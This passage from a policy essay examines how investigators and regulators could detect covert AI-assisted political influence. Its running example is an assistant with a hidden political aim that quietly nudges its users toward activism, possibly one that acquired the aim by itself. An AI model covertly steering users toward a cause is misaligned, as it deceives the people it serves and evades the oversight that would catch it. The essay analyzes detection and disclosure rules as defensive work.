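Investigators often expose hidden campaigns by following money, without access to anyone's private conversations. Philip Dowdell did this in *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (Model Republic, November 2026). More than 80 influencers on X had shared links to articles that mostly favored the AI industry, including some that defended selling Nvidia's chips to China. Most of their posts didn't mention a sponsor, but Dowdell concluded that the influencers had probably been paid.

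The shortened links revealed the arrangement. They usually passed through the same intermediate address before reaching an article, and that address carried a code for the influencer and the campaign. A marketing firm would need such a code to count clicks and pay for them. Dowdell found more than 8,000 posts with these links, most for campaigns unrelated to AI.

Several clues connected the address to Urban Legend, an influencer marketing firm. Many of the links led to pages whose addresses named the firm as the source of the visit. A creator who had told WIRED about a contract with Urban Legend had used links that worked the same way. An archived copy of the firm's software from 2023 included the terms on which the firm paid creators. One influencer who had shared more than a hundred of the links also publicly invited others to sign up with the firm as paid influencers.

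The evidence about who was paying Urban Legend is much weaker. One influencer labeled a post as an ad and named Build American AI, a political group that does not disclose its donors. For other campaigns, Dowdell could point only to whose interests the articles served or who had written them. Urban Legend declined to comment.

| Trail | Influencer campaigns | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking links | Led to one marketing firm | None, because nobody is counting clicks to pay for them |
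| Payment terms | Survived in an archived copy of the firm's software | None between the assistant and its followers |
| A participant's own words | An influencer advertised the firm's sign-up page | A follower may mention the assistant but doesn't know it had an aim |
| A labeled ad | Named one political group | None |
| The sponsor's own records | Not public | May exist, depending on who the director is |

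Apps and organizers leave evidence because they have to reach participants. Reporters could examine LogiVote because it advertises to campaigns, and researchers could join the Indian WhatsApp groups because the organizers wanted volunteers to find them. In the running example, the only app is the assistant, which followers installed for other reasons, and they have no organizer to describe.

The remaining evidence is on the director's side and depends on where the aim came from. If a client paid the company to promote the cause, there may be an invoice, even though no money reached the followers. Someone also had to write the instructions or alter the training data, and colleagues may have noticed. Any of these people could talk to a journalist, as the activist who worked undercover at the Internet Research Agency did. An outsider who tampered with the assistant would have fewer accomplices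 but might leave traces in the company's security logs.

If the AI acquired the aim by itself, there would be no client, no payment and no insider who could reveal the plan, though staff might notice strange test results. The evidence would then consist of the model, its training records and its conversations.

Leaks can also confirm what a provider finds. In 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories described a surveillance product from a company called S2T, using a brochure found in leaked Colombian military files. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was using Claude to build a platform for sorting social media users by location and political leaning. The account appeared to belong to S2T or someone working for it, and the platform closely matched the brochure. The match made both sources more credible, since a brochure may exaggerate and a provider can see only activity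 on its own product.

### What disclosure laws would reach

#### The EU AI Act

The main transparency duties in the EU's AI Act are in Article 50 and apply from August 2, 2026, under the act's original timetable. Companies must design assistants so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses AI professionally to generate text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it. This duty doesn't apply if a human has reviewed the text and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

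The exception matters most for cyborg propaganda. Kunst and colleagues argue that because the act divides content into human and machine-made, a post's synthetic origin is "legally laundered" when a citizen approves it. The act doesn't specify how thorough a review must be, so it is debatable whether two taps on a phone count. But participants may not need the exception, because the duty to disclose falls on "deployers", and the act's definition of that term excludes people who use AI for personal, nonprofessional purposes.

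The exception isn't needed in the running example. The followers write their own posts, so there is no AI text to label, and they already know the assistant is an AI. Article 50 doesn't require anyone to disclose an assistant's goal.

Article 5 comes closer, because it bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban covers systems that have this effect without having it as their objective, so it might apply even if no human intended the result. But the technique must seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so. A regulator would struggle to show that this standard is met when someone signs a petition they agree with.

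#### Access to data for researchers

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers approved by a national regulator can request nonpublic data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, including harm to public debate and elections. A service counts as very large if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025.

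Researchers could use Article 40 to study how the followers' posts spread, or to look for login patterns that normally only platforms can check. In the running example, they would find 15,000 ordinary people. They also need the followers' conversations with the assistant, which the act covers only if the European Commission designates the assistant, or part of it, as a very large platform or search engine. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, so it would be large enough to designate. But a designation based on search might not give researchers access to a user's other conversations, and an assistant with a few million users would not be covered, however political it was.

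#### Registers of agents, campaigns and lobbyists

The US Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people to register if they do political work in the United States at the request or direction of a foreign government or other foreign principal. If a foreign government had tampered with the assistant, anyone in the United States who knowingly helped would have to register. The followers could hardly do so, since they don't know a foreign government is involved. The act has also been a weaker threat since February 2025, when the US attorney general limited criminal charges under it to conduct resembling traditional espionage.

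American campaign finance law mainly covers money spent on elections, and it exempts unpaid political activity by individuals online. A movement that petitions for a bill is closer to lobbying, but the federal lobbying register doesn't cover campaigns that only urge the public to contact officials, although some states' registers do. These laws are meant to reveal who is paying. A sponsor who paid the company might have to report the payment, depending on the cause and the state, but an AI pursuing its own aim has no spending to disclose.

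#### Registering coordination hubs

Kunst and colleagues propose treating the companies that coordinate cyborg propaganda as political action committees, the US organizations that must disclose their funders and spending. They want regulators to focus on these companies, which they call "hubs", instead of on individual posts. They also want rules on access to platform data modeled on the Digital Services Act, and international standards that penalize platforms for amplifying synthetically coordinated content.

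Registration makes sense for a company like LogiVote, which has an office, clients, and a product designed to coordinate political speech. The people who post would keep their right to say what they like without registering. The proposal would be less effective against a hub in a country that refuses to cooperate, and Kunst and colleagues acknowledge that nondemocratic actors face no comparable accountability.

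An assistant with a hidden aim would not be registered as a hub, because registration would reveal the aim. Lawmakers could widen the definition to include any service that encourages many people to take political action, but it would then cover every general-purpose assistant that helps users write to their representatives, and many newsletters. Lawmakers might do better with a narrower rule that requires providers to test their assistants for political favoritism, using something like the matched messages described above, and to let outside auditors repeat the tests. This rule wouldn't depend on anyone disclosing an aim, and auditors could apply it without reading users' conversations.

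### Who could combine the records

Someone has to combine evidence from AI providers and social platforms to tell whether a biased assistant contributed to a surge of activism. The provider may find the bias without knowing whether anyone acted on it, while the platform may notice the surge without knowing what preceded it.

Companies already share information about ordinary influence operations. Jessica Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that Meta acted against accounts connected to the Burke Institute after reviewing information from OpenAI, and that Meta reported the operators had tried to plant fabricated papers on academic research sites. Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues that AI companies should publish threat reports as routinely as social media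 companies do. The companies in that case were exchanging details of a few fake accounts, whereas in the running example a provider would have to hand over the names of thousands of customers who had done nothing wrong.

It could avoid this by sharing only totals. Cryptographic methods let two companies count the people on both of their lists without showing each other the names. Suppose a provider discovers the tilt early and corrects the assistant for a random half of the 100,000 sympathizers a few weeks before the other half. On the example's figures, about 2,500 people in the first group would become active, compared with 7,500 in the second. Because the groups were chosen at random, commitment to the cause couldn't explain the difference. This would be much stronger evidence than an outage could provide. But the provider would knowingly leave half of the users exposed for a few weeks,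 which would be hard to justify unless it needed that time to introduce the correction anyway.

Meta runs both Facebook and an AI assistant, Google owns YouTube and Gemini, and X has Grok, so these companies wouldn't need a partner to connect conversations with posts. They are in the best position to do this, and for the same reason they would be the most worrying suspects. A court could order separate companies to produce their records, but a judge would first want grounds for suspicion, and a statistical flag with a 7% chance of being right would be weak grounds.

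Outside access to platforms has worsened since 2024. That August, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which journalists and researchers had used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open mainly to academics and nonprofits that apply for access. In 2025, the US government disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence and announced it would fold the center Brandt had led into other offices.

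Europe, by contrast, has opened a route to nonpublic data, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. AI providers' threat reports are another new source of evidence. OpenAI published its first on influence operations in May 2024, and Anthropic has published several since March 2025, though both companies choose which cases to describe.

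None of this gives outsiders routine access to chatbot conversations. The best-known public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, each contain about a million conversations, but these come from people who used chatbots through special research sites, so they would not include what an assistant told its own users about a petition.
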